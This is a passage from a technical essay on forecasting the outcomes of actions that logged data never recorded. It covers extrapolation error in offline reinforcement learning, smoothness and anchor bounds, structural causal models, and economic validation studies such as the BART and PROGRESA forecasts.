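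With fifty supported and fifty unsupported options, the highest forecast is typically about 0.2 among the supported ones and about 2.2 among the unsupported ones, so the planner nearly always picks an unsupported option. Searching more options raises the winning forecast further, even though every option is worth nothing. If one of the supported options were truly worth 1, the planner would still pass it over more than 999 times in 1,000.

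An approver can't detect this bias by testing the predictor on randomly chosen actions, because its errors on those actions average zero. The bias appears only among the actions the planner selects. A planner can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each forecast, but that requires a way to identify which forecasts are uncertain.

### Learning from a fixed batch

Researchers met this problem early in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to earn reward from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't try anything new. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The learner repeatedly moves this estimate towards

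r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that followed, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. The batch supplies r and s′, but it may contain no record of the action that wins the maximum.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the result extrapolation error. They prove that a learner that stores its values in a table converges to the best policy for an altered world, in which any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the starting value the programmer assigned it. A neural network replaces that arbitrary number with an extrapolated one. The error also spreads to recorded actions, because their values depend on the highest estimated value at the next step. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1 that recurs at every step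 inflates the value by 99.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot by training a new learner on each of three batches of data. The first held a million varied steps from an agent that acted with a lot of random noise. The second came from an agent that was still learning, and the new learner trained on the same data at the same time. The third held a million steps from a trained expert. In every case, the new learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data. When both trained on identical data, the gap appeared in every trial. With the expert's data, the learner soon moved to actions the expert had never taken, because it extrapolated higher values for them, and its value estimates diverged.

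An agent that can act corrects such mistakes by trying the unfamiliar action it overrated, recording the poor result and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this optimism can even help the agent explore, but an agent limited to a fixed batch of data never gets to make the correction. An approver who refuses every unsupported proposal puts the agent in much the same position. If 240 minutes would have been worse than forecast, the logs never show it, so the agent may keep proposing it.

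Their remedy is to keep the learner close to the recorded actions. A second model generates actions that resemble those in the batch, and the learner chooses among them. They prove that, in a world without randomness, the table version of this method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any state in the batch. The drawback is that such a learner would not propose 240 minutes.

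Extrapolation error can grow in a loop, according to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021). Because neural networks are smooth, raising the value of one action also raises the values of its neighbours, and the overestimated value can rise in turn. *For SALE* (2023) reports extrapolation error in a method that describes each pair of state and action by a learned list of numbers. For a simulated four-legged robot, the method expands an action of 8 numbers into a description of 256. The paper hypothesizes that the extra dimensions make unseen actions look much more different from the recorded ones. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that reweighting the batch doesn't help here either.

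### Designs chosen by the model that scores them

Protein design involves the same selection. Biologists measure how well some protein sequences work, fit a model to the results, and use it to choose which new sequences to make. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls the resulting mismatch feedback covariate shift. As in ordinary covariate shift, the new cases come from a different distribution than the training cases, but here the training data also influence which new cases appear, through the model.

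Suppose measurement noise makes one sequence look better than it is. The model then overrates similar sequences, so the biologists make those. The noise affects both the choice of sequences and the model's errors on them, so those errors don't average out.

Conformal prediction gives each forecast a set of values that contains the truth with a chosen frequency. The paper extends the method so that this guarantee still holds under this feedback, for any regression model. According to the paper, the same dependence arises in adaptive experiments and in Bayesian optimisation, where a model repeatedly picks the next point to test. An agent also creates this dependence when it fits a predictor to a service's logs and then searches the forecasts for the best setting.

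### Plans that succeed only inside the model

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a language model's forecasts can be from the true results in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that take effect at the same time. The model predicts the next board and a rules engine computes the true one, so forecasts can be checked even for actions that no recorded game contains.

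An agent played ten rounds from each of 500 starting positions, and it succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) as it had at the start. In the real engine, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. Ni and colleagues then had it play in a simulation run by a language model, which received only the agent's orders and had to generate the other players' orders, and they replayed the resulting orders in the engine.

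| Language model | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on game records | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, no extra training | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol, no extra training | 83.6% | 39.8% |

All four models made the plans look better than they were. Some of the shortfall in the engine comes from the replay, since the agent can't adapt its orders when the real board differs from the imagined one. When Qwen3-1.7B received every player's orders, the plans succeeded 55.8% of the time inside the model and 50.8% in the engine, which is still below 65.0%. The gap between the model and the engine isn't a selection effect, because the agent followed a fixed policy and didn't search for the plan with the best forecast.

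A separate experiment measured selection directly. Before each round of movement, the agent drew several candidate sets of orders. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on more records predicted the board after each set, and the agent played the set with the best predicted board. When the model wasn't given the other players' orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the real gain did not. When it was given them, the agent won more supply centres with more candidates, and with ten it did almost as well as if the engine had scored them.

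Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to the other players' unknown actions. The agent's orders were often ordinary, but the outcome depended on the combined orders of seven players. Another test, in which they replaced the agent's recorded orders with alternatives, supports this explanation. When the engine showed that the new orders changed nothing on the board, the smaller Qwen model still predicted a change in 51.5% of cases, but in only 33.1% when it was given the other players' orders. The two GPT-6 models, which were not trained on game records, did not improve when given those orders, so knowing the full combination helped only models that had learned how the game responds to such combinations.

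## Bounds from smoothness

From the logs alone, the failure rate at 240 minutes could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A limit on how fast the failure rate can change with the lifetime is about the weakest assumption that narrows this range. An operator who has seen 2% of requests fail at 60 minutes would not expect 90% to fail at 61. If she can put a number on the most the failure rate could change per extra minute, she can use the records at 60 minutes to bound the rate at 240.

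### From a rate to a range

Write m(a) for the average failure rate at lifetime a, and suppose that for every two lifetimes

|m(a) − m(a′)| ≤ L · |a − a′|

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant L. Here L is the largest possible change in percentage points per minute. Since 240 minutes is 180 minutes away from 60, where the failure rate is 2%,

2% − 180L ≤ m(240) ≤ 2% + 180L

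With L = 0.05, the upper end is 11%. The lower end is −7%, which becomes 0 because a failure rate can't be negative. The records at 30 and 10 minutes give ranges with upper ends of 11.9% and 12.7%. The true rate has to lie in all three ranges, so the approver can use the lowest upper end, 11%.

| Largest change per minute (L) | Failure rate at 240 minutes, from the record at 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.2% to 3.8% |
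| 0.02 points | 0% to 5.6% |
| 0.05 points | 0% to 11% |
| 0.21 points | 0% to 40% |
| 0.55 points | 0% to 100% |

The logs rule out the first row, although it looks the most useful. The failure rate rose from 1.4% at 30 minutes to 2% at 60, or 0.02 points a minute, so L cannot be as low as 0.01. World B's 40% lies outside the bounds in the first three rows. Including it requires an L of about 0.21 (38 points over 180 minutes), which is about ten times the steepest rise in the logs.

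The logs can show that a proposed L is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough, because any estimate of L from them is the same in world A as in world B. Khan and colleagues therefore treat the steepest slope of a fitted curve as a lower limit on L, and warn that the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no data. The lower limit also depends on the fitted model. The decision tree's prediction jumps from 1.4% to 2% at 45 minutes, which implies a very large L near the jump, so Khan and colleagues recommend smooth models such as splines.

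The smoothness assumption applies to average failure rates, not to the rates of single blocks. Two blocks with the same load and lifetime can have different failure rates by chance, which no finite L allows because the distance between them is zero.

If we also assume that a longer lifetime never lowers the failure rate, the lower end of every range in the table rises to at least 2%. The upper end, which matters more to the approver, does not change.

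### Rules that the logs partly support

Without further assumptions, the failure rate of the compromise, 240 minutes under low load and 60 under high load, is only known to be between 1.4% and 61.4%. Low-load blocks fail 1% of the time at 60 minutes, so with L = 0.05 they fail between 0 and 10% of the time at 240. They make up 60% of all blocks, so they add at most 6 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is therefore between 1.4% and 7.4%.

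This follows the split that Khan and colleagues use, but they assume smoothness across circumstances for a fixed action. Suppose operators had used 240 minutes only when load was at most 300 requests a second, and 1.5% of requests failed at that load. If the failure rate changes by at most 0.01 points for each extra request a second, it lies between 0 and 3.5% at 500 requests a second. If no block ever ran at 240 minutes, there is no record of that action to extrapolate from, and the range returns to 0 to 100%. Bounding the failure rate under the agent's actual proposal requires assuming smoothness in the action itself.

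The method treats the outcome of each unsupported case as an unknown number. A linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) finds the values that give the rule the lowest possible average outcome. In this program, supported cases keep the outcomes that a fitted model μ̂ gives them, and the outcomes of any two cases may differ by at most L times the distance d between them. A second program finds the highest possible average under the same conditions. With n cases there are about n²/2 pairs to constrain, and a general solver could need on the order of n⁵ steps.

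Nobody has to run the solver, because the programs have a solution in closed form. The lowest possible outcome for an unsupported case i is

max over supported cases j of [ μ̂(Xⱼ) − L · d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ]

and the highest is the minimum of the same expression with a plus sign. This takes about n² steps. It works because unsupported cases never tighten each other's ranges. A limit that passes from a supported case to an unsupported one, and from there to a second, has travelled at least as far as a limit that goes directly, so it is never tighter. The shortcut disappears if the analyst also assumes that outcomes only rise.

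Under the same assumption, no amount of logged data can narrow this range further. Estimates of the range from finite logs improve slowly. With d recorded circumstances and n records, the mean squared error of each estimated end shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. With five circumstances, halving that error takes about 11 times as many records.

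They tested the method on two real data sets with simulated logging policies. The first contains 1,299 yeast records, each with eight measurements between 0 and 1 and one of four labels. An action is a guess at the label, and a correct guess scores 1. The logging policy matched the proposed policy except that it never made guesses that the proposed policy had less than a 5% chance of making. The table shows how often the range contained the true average score, give or take 0.01.

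| L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| no limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

At L = 1 and L = 2, the fitted outcomes in larger samples violated the smoothness limit, so the programs usually had no solution and the method gave no range. The figures for small samples are low because the ranges do not account for sampling error. The remaining values of L impose only loose limits. At L = 5, if two records differ by 0.2 in one measurement and agree on the rest, the outcome of one does not limit the outcome of the other.

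The second data set comes from Yahoo's front page, which in 2009 showed visitors featured articles at random and recorded their clicks. Khan and colleagues took one hour of visits and discarded records to imitate a policy that showed only the more promising articles to visitors who scored 0.5 or less on one measurement. They then evaluated policies with lower cut-offs, which would show the other articles to some of those visitors. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits were unsupported, depending on the cut-off.

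The fitted model overestimated the click rates of the new policies, and both its error and the width of the ranges grew with the share of unsupported visits. At L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. At larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the 95% interval computed from the randomised data.

Khan and colleagues advise analysts to state what the policy has to achieve and work out how smooth the outcome must be to guarantee it, instead of committing to one L. In the Yahoo data, one policy was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% if L was at most 0.5. An approver who would accept a failure rate of up to 10% at 240 minutes needs L to be at most 0.044, about twice the steepest rise in the logs. Someone who knows how the cache works would have to judge whether it behaves that smoothly.

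### Anchors at the edge of the data

Real proposals often change an action and apply it in new circumstances. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) measure distance over the action and the circumstances together. They study policies that adjust each person's existing exposure, such as a 20% cut in pesticides.

The analyst marks out a region of adequate positivity, where the data are dense enough to trust a fitted model. By default this is the convex hull of the recorded cases, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, drawn separately for each category of person. Inside the region, the analyst uses the model's prediction. The analyst projects each case outside the region to the nearest point in it, called the anchor, and assumes that the outcomes at the two points differ by at most L times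 the distance between them. At the web service, the hull of the recorded lifetimes runs from 10 to 60 minutes, so a lifetime of 240 minutes is projected to 60, and the range is again 2% ± 180L. The method treats structural and practical violations of positivity alike because a model is unreliable in both cases.

The nearest anchor gives the narrowest range of any single anchor, but combining several can narrow it further. Suppose the nearest anchor is 3 units away and has a 2% failure rate, while another is 3.2 units away and has a 1% rate. With L = 1 percentage point per unit, their upper bounds are 5% and 4.2%, so using both anchors gives the lower one. Koo and colleagues use only the nearest anchor, even though the range can be wider, because the result is easier to interpret and to attach a confidence interval to. To compute that interval, they also have to move the anchors slightly inside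 the region. Projection puts every anchor on the region's boundary, where a continuous distribution has no probability, so reweighting the records can't reproduce the anchors.

The limit has to hold only between each outside case and its anchor, not between every pair of points, provided the outcome is smooth inside the region. If the failure rate in world B stays at 2% until the tokens expire at 120 minutes, it then climbs 38 points over the next 120 minutes, an average of about 0.32 points a minute. An L of 0.21 still gives a range that reaches 40% at 240 minutes, because the flat stretch lowers the average slope from the anchor. The same L could be too small at 180 minutes.

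In simulations with two exposures, Koo and colleagues cut the first by 30% and compared their 95% intervals with those of a standard method that relies on the fitted model everywhere. Their intervals contained the truth at least 95% of the time in every reported setting. The standard method's coverage fell as low as 60% where the exposure had a hard lower limit, and did not improve steadily with more data. When Koo and colleagues set L to half its true value, their intervals' average coverage was still 97%. At a quarter of the true value, it dropped to 93%, and coverage was below 95% for four of the six kinds of simulated data. All the outcome curves were smooth, so the simulations don't show how the method performs when the curve has a threshold.

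They also reanalysed data on 259 mothers from Salinas, California, to ask whether lower exposure to pesticides would reduce later hypertension. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes were strongly correlated, so changing one alone creates mixtures that nobody in the data had. Cutting all seven together by up to 20% kept at least 97% of cases inside the region, and any effect was tiny under both methods. Cutting only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, by 5% moved a quarter of the cases outside the region, and cutting them by 20% moved nearly half outside.

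For neonicotinoids, the standard method found a protective association at every size of cut, and its estimates of the benefit looked more precise for larger cuts. Koo and colleagues then allowed the probability of hypertension to change by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, about the rate they had estimated from the fitted model inside the region. For cuts of 5% or more, their intervals included zero, so the data don't establish whether cutting neonicotinoids alone helps. One weakness is that the reanalysis drew the region from the full sample, which the paper's theory doesn't cover. A version consistent with the theory gave intervals four to 28 times wider.

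### Taking the limit from the data

An analyst who prefers not to choose L can instead assume, as Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) do in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, that the curve's slope outside the data is never more extreme than the slopes inside. This sets a minimum slope as well as a maximum. In two simulated examples, one with a straight-line relationship and one with a curved relationship, a straight line fitted the data about equally well but extrapolated badly in the curved example. Their intervals stayed narrow in the straight-line example and widened in the curved one to reflect the uncertainty.

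The smoothness assumption can limit the slope (first order), the curvature (second order) or a higher derivative, and the choice changes the bounds. The parabola through the three recorded averages has a slope that rises from 0.006 to 0.026 percentage points a minute between 10 and 60 minutes. If the slope stays in that range, the failure rate rises from 2% at 60 minutes to between 2% + 180 × 0.006 and 2% + 180 × 0.026 at 240 minutes, or 3.1% to 6.7%. If the curvature stays in its observed range instead, the bounds shrink to a single value, 13.2%, because a parabola's curvature is the same everywhere.

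Both versions start from the same curve, but their ranges don't overlap, and neither range contains the true value in world A or world B. World A's true value falls outside both ranges because its failure rate levels off beyond 60 minutes, while the fitted curve's slope is never zero between 10 and 60 minutes.

Pfister and Bühlmann also score how much a prediction extrapolates by dividing the width of the range by the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. A score above 1 means that extrapolation could cause more error than the noise. If blocks at the same setting vary by about 0.5 points, the first-order score at 240 minutes is 3.6/0.5, or about 7. The second-order score is zero, although no block ever ran at that setting. A low score is therefore a reason to trust the prediction only if one accepts the smoothness assumption behind it.

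### Weights below zero

Extrapolation is also visible in how an estimator uses the records. The straight line's prediction is a weighted sum of the three recorded averages, and the weights depend on the lifetime in question:

| Prediction for | Weight on 10 minutes | Weight on 30 minutes | Weight on 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 240 minutes | −3.47 | −0.21 | 4.68 |

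At 50 minutes, the line's prediction is an ordinary average of the recorded failure rates. At 240 minutes, the line predicts 4.9% by multiplying the 60-minute rate by 4.68 and giving most of the other rates negative weights. A decision tree never uses negative weights, so it can't predict a failure rate above the highest recorded average.

Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, derive a worst-case error bound from such weights. If the outcome is a straight line through the origin, a negative weight on a record at x equals a positive weight on an imagined record at −x. If it isn't a straight line, the substitution causes an error, and a smoothness assumption limits how large. For a Lipschitz outcome with constant L, once the analyst has shifted the outcomes so that the curve passes through the origin, this part of the error is at most

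2L · Σ |wᵢ| · ‖xᵢ‖, summed over the records with negative weights

where wᵢ is a record's weight and ‖xᵢ‖ its distance from the origin. The full bound adds a term for noise and one for the mismatch between the reweighted records and the target. The mismatch term contains the unknown outcome at the target, so the bound gives no number for 240 minutes without a further assumption about that outcome.

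Arbour and colleagues' estimator penalises negative weights by an adjustable amount, and they recommend trying the whole range of penalties to see how far the estimate moves. At the web service, if the weights must add up to one, the estimate for 240 minutes falls from the line's 4.9% with no penalty to 2% with a very large one. This change shows how much the estimate depends on the line, but it doesn't bound the failure rate, which is 40% in world B.

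Arbour and colleagues applied the method to a trial that compared two drugs for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine, in 1,271 people. They wanted to compare the drugs in Hispanic women with a history of using amphetamines and benzodiazepines, a group the trial had under-represented. With no penalty, the estimated difference in relapse matched that of linear regression. As the penalty grew, the estimated difference shrank towards zero and sometimes changed sign. They advise caution with estimates for this group, since the trial's data aren't enough to tell which drug suits it better.

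### What counts as a small change

Every one of these bounds depends on a chosen measure of distance, even for a dose or a lifetime, where the difference between two numbers is a natural choice. If the approver counts doublings instead of minutes, the step from 30 to 60 minutes is one doubling. That step raised the failure rate by 0.6 points, so the smallest L that fits the logs is 0.6 points per doubling. Going from 60 to 240 minutes takes two doublings, which gives a range of 0.8% to 3.2%. With distance measured in minutes, the range was 0 to 5.6%. Both ranges use the steepest rise in the logs as the limit and differ only in how they measure distance.

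Measuring distance across several variables requires deciding how many requests per second count as much as one minute. Koo and colleagues divide each variable by its standard deviation in the data, so the answer depends on how widely past operators happened to vary each setting. Adding variables also increases the distance between cases. If each case has 600 measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random cases are typically about 10 units apart. At L = 0.1 per unit, the probability of failure can change by 1 over that distance, so knowing it for one case places no limit on it for the other.

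Smoothness is even harder to use with categories such as token formats, because nothing lies halfway between two formats. If analysts count any two formats as one unit apart, L has to be as large as the biggest difference in outcome between formats. Khan and colleagues warn that the assumption may then hold only for large L. Pfister and Bühlmann allow categories only where their method doesn't have to extrapolate across them, and Koo and colleagues require an anchor within each category. For a format that nobody has used, none of these methods can do much better than the worst-case range.

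When actions are described in words, similar descriptions can name very different actions. "Restart the servers one at a time" and "restart the servers all at a time" differ by one word, but only the second takes the service down. A distance that counts changed words would put these two close together, so L would have to be huge. A useful distance would have to reflect what the actions do, which is close to what the approver is trying to find out. One attempt at this is to have a model learn the distance from the outcomes of past actions.

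### Thresholds

The smoothness assumption fails at thresholds, where a small change in the action has a large effect. Water expands by only about 3% as it warms from 20 to 90 °C, but at 100 °C it turns to steam that fills more than 1,600 times the space. An L estimated between 20 and 90 °C would be far too small to bound the expansion at boiling.

The logs end before World B's threshold at 120 minutes, so the steepest slope in them is small and the bounds look tight. If the logs had included lifetimes on both sides of the threshold, the steepest slope would have been large and the bounds wide. Estimating L from the data therefore gives the tightest bounds when all the records come from one side of a threshold.

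A limit on the rate of change is easier to defend over a range with no known threshold. If the approver reads in the login server's configuration that tokens expire after 120 minutes, she can apply L = 0.05 up to 120 minutes, where it gives a failure rate between 0 and 5%, but she should not use it for 240 minutes.

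## Building a new action's effect from known mechanisms

In the last example, the approver learned from the login server's configuration that tokens expire after 120 minutes. For the smoothness bounds, that fact was only a reason to stop at 120. But an expiry time is part of a mechanism, a stable rule by which some quantities in a system determine another. If she knows the mechanisms that connect the cache lifetime to failures, she can calculate the failure rate at 240 minutes even though no block ran at that lifetime.

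The calculation assumes what causal researchers call modularity, meaning that an action replaces the mechanism that used to set one quantity and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. When the agent sets the token lifetime to 240 minutes, the operators' habits no longer determine it, but tokens still age and expire by the same rules.

### The token cache as a set of equations

A structural causal model writes each mechanism as an equation, in which the right-hand side determines the left. For a single request to the web service, the equations could be:

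X := high load with probability 0.4, otherwise low load

A := the operators' choice of lifetime, given X

G := U · A

E := 1 if G > 120, otherwise 0

F := 1 with probability b(min(A, 60), X) if E = 0, and with probability 0.78 if E = 1

G is the age in minutes of the cached token the request relies on. U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, because requests arrive evenly over a token's time in the cache and each check with the login server renews the token. E is 1 if the token has expired, and F is 1 if the request fails.

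The 120 comes from the configuration file. The failure rate of requests with a valid token, b, comes from the logs, and at 60 minutes it is 1% under low load and 3.5% under high load. Suppose these failures happen when a user's permissions change after the service has cached the token, and that the login server sends out all such changes every hour. Then extending the lifetime beyond 60 minutes doesn't make the failures more common, which is why the last equation contains min(A, 60). The 0.78 comes from the developers' test suite, in which 78% of requests with deliberately expired tokens fail. The rest are for pages that don't need a valid token.

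To forecast the effect of the agent's proposal, the approver replaces the second equation with A := 240 and keeps the other four unchanged. Token ages are then spread evenly from 0 to 240 minutes, so half of all requests rely on an expired token. The failure rate is 39.5% under low load (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 78%) and 40.75% under high load. The average, weighted by how often each load occurs, is 40%, as in world B.

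| Token lifetime | Requests that rely on an expired token | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | none | 2% |
| 120 minutes | none | 2% |
| 150 minutes | 20% | 17.2% |
| 180 minutes | 33% | 27.3% |
| 240 minutes | 50% | 40% |

If the configuration file gave an expiry time of 24 hours, the same equations would predict 2% at every lifetime in the table, as in world A. Some other inputs matter much less. If ordinary failures were 5% at 240 minutes instead of 2%, the forecast would rise only from 40% to 41.5%. But if only half of the requests with expired tokens failed, the forecast would drop to 26%.

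The general rule multiplies the mechanisms together. Causal researchers write do(A = a) for imposing the value a, and here

P(x, g, e, f | do(A = a)) = P(x) · P(g | a) · P(e | g) · P(f | a, x, e)

The logging policy π(a | x) does not appear in the product, so it is not a problem that its value is zero at 240 minutes. But positivity now applies to the inputs of each mechanism instead of to the action as a whole, so each remaining factor needs its own supporting data. The logs contain no expired tokens, so the approver had to get their failure rate from the test suite. She also needed the hourly updates to say anything about valid tokens cached for four hours.

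### Conditions for forecasting new combinations

An analyst who doesn't know the mechanisms can still assume something about how settings combine. The simplest such assumption is additivity, under which each setting shifts the average outcome by the same amount whatever the others are. If m(a, v) is the average failure rate at cache lifetime a and token validity v, additivity gives

m(a, v) = m(a, v₀) + m(a₀, v) − m(a₀, v₀)

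for any reference values a₀ and v₀. Three recorded combinations then determine a fourth that nobody has tried. For ten settings with three values each, the analyst needs 21 numbers instead of 59,049 (one baseline and two shifts per setting). Letting every pair of settings interact raises the count to 201.

The records also have to link the settings. These can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each lifetime and each token validity, and a line between two dots if the logs contain them together. Without further assumptions, an additive model can forecast a missing pair only if a path joins its two dots. If operators had used 45-minute tokens only with short lifetimes and all-day tokens only with the 60-minute lifetime, no path would join the two groups, and the data could not separate the effect of the tokens from that of the lifetime.

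Even with a path, the additive forecast can be badly wrong. In the example of the 45-minute tokens, suppose that 1.4% of requests fail at a lifetime of 30 minutes with either kind of token, and 2% fail at 60 minutes with all-day tokens. Additivity then predicts that 2% will fail at 60 minutes with 45-minute tokens. The equations, with 45 in place of 120, predict that a quarter of requests will rely on an expired token and that 21% will fail. They capture the interaction because one of them contains both the token's age and its validity.

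Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. If 1% of requests fail at baseline, 2% after one change and 3% after another, adding the effects gives a 4% failure rate for both changes together, while multiplying them gives 6%. Researchers can't tell which is right from the single changes alone. They need results from some combined actions, such as the measured gene pairs that biologists hold out for testing.

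Factor graphs give a more general condition. They show which settings affect which parts of a system's probability distribution. Suppose a system has three switches, each 0 or 1, and the distribution of its measured state x splits into two factors, one affected by the first two switches and the other by the last two:

p(x; a₁, a₂, a₃) ∝ f(x; a₁, a₂) · g(x; a₂, a₃)

Then the distribution with all three switches on follows from three others:

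p(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ p(x; 1, 1, 0) · p(x; 0, 1, 1) / p(x; 0, 1, 0)

The unknown factors cancel, so the prediction doesn't require estimating them separately or knowing which variable causes which. If x is whether a request fails, and the failure rates in the three recorded cases are 2%, 3% and 1%, the formula gives 5.9%. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff et al., 2023) gives conditions under which recorded experiments determine the effect of a new one, for factor graphs in general. The formula requires another form of positivity, because the division is undefined for any state that never occurs with only the middle switch on.

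A modular causal model is a special case of a factor graph in which each action changes a single factor, the mechanism of the quantity it sets. Records of actions that each set one quantity can then be enough to predict the effects of actions that set several. Neither additivity nor factor graphs help predict the effect of 240 minutes, because no recorded combination includes that value.

### Policies as changes to prices and incomes

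Economists had this idea long before machine learning researchers took it up. Heckman (2010) explains in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that "structural" originally described a relationship that stays the same under a class of policy changes and can therefore be used to make valid forecasts for policies in that class.

Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace this invariance requirement to Marschak's work in 1953 and Lucas's in 1976. Lucas argued that people adapt to a policy, so a pattern fitted under an old policy may not hold under a new one. For example, a central bank may find that unemployment falls when inflation rises unexpectedly. If it then raises inflation on purpose, people come to expect the higher inflation and the pattern can disappear. A forecaster should therefore model what stays fixed, such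 as people's preferences, and calculate how their behaviour changes.

Todd and Wolpin show how to predict the effect of a welfare benefit that doesn't exist yet. The government would pay b to unmarried mothers who don't work. Without the benefit, a woman with other income y and a possible wage w can spend y + w if she works and y if she doesn't. With it, she can spend y + w or y + b. A woman with other income y + b and a possible wage of w − b has the same choices today. If the benefit is $150 a week, a woman with $100 of other income and a possible wage of $400 should therefore behave like a woman who now has $250 of other income and a possible wage of $250. The researcher compares the employment rates of the two groups and averages the differences across incomes and wages. No one in the data needs to have received the benefit.

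The method needs overlap in incomes and wages. A benefit larger than a woman's wage turns that wage negative, and no woman in the records has a negative wage. The method also assumes that only money matters, which is false if women feel stigma about claiming welfare. Researchers can't rewrite every programme this way, so most assume specific formulas for preferences and for the influences they can't observe.

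The results can be sensitive to those formulas. Heckman describes some early structural estimates of how taxes and wages affect work as "absurd", and says such problems drove many economists away from explicit models. He advocates a compromise he calls Marschak's Maxim, which is to estimate only the combinations of parameters that the policy question requires. The approver follows it when she asks what share of requests with expired tokens fail, without modelling what each request does.

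### Forecasting a train line before it opened

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would use BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new electric railway, before it opened, a project he describes in Access Magazine. Planners at the time mostly modelled traffic between zones of a city, and those models had trouble with a new kind of transport. McFadden instead modelled how individual travellers choose. He described each option by attributes such as cost, travel time and walking time, and estimated from existing choices how much people cared about each. BART could be described by the same attributes, so he could use these estimates to forecast how many people would ride it.

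Daniel McFadden forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. BART's initial forecast of total ridership was also far too high, at 258,500 riders for 1975 against an actual 131,400, according to Access Magazine (2016).

McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. An accurate total is weak evidence that the mechanism is right, because errors in the parts can cancel.

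Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, shows what happens when they don't. He fitted a model to the choices of 771 workers before BART and compared its forecasts with a sample taken afterwards. The model gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

where vᵢ is a weighted sum of the option's attributes and the traveller's circumstances, and j runs over all the options. The estimated weight on walking was −0.0689 a minute, so ten more minutes of walking per round trip halve an option's odds against any other. Adding a train doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of driving and taking the bus, which is this model's version of modularity. Train notes that he could not have made the forecasts without it.

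| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, almost twice the actual 6.8%. It overpredicted only the number of people who would walk to the station, and underpredicted the number who would get there by bus or car. Train looked for the cause. Two alternative models that dropped the fixed ratio still predicted 35% and 22% too much public transport, compared with 37% for the original, so the ratio was not the main problem. People also did not value time on a train significantly differently from time on a bus. But a model fitted to the later data showed that walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback that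 walking to a bus did not, while the forecast treated the two as alike in everything left out of the model. The data on walking times to bus stops were also wrong, because they included proposed bus lines that had not been added.

### Predicting a school subsidy from children's wages

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. In one phase, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used this experiment to test forecasts from a model of family decisions. They fitted the model to data on the control families and pre-payment data on the treated families, then predicted how the treated families would respond to the payments.

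The data contained no variation in subsidies or school fees, but they included children's wages. A child who attends school gives up earnings, so a payment for attendance changes a family's choice much as a lower child wage would. The model also included decisions about having more children and assumed that parents plan for the rest of their lives. The table gives its predictions for 1998. A child is "behind" if they have completed fewer grades than possible for their age. Effects are in percentage points, and the ranges cover three ways of calculating each effect.

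| Group | Actual attendance with subsidy | Predicted attendance | Effect in the experiment | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind, finished sixth grade | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind, finished sixth grade | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

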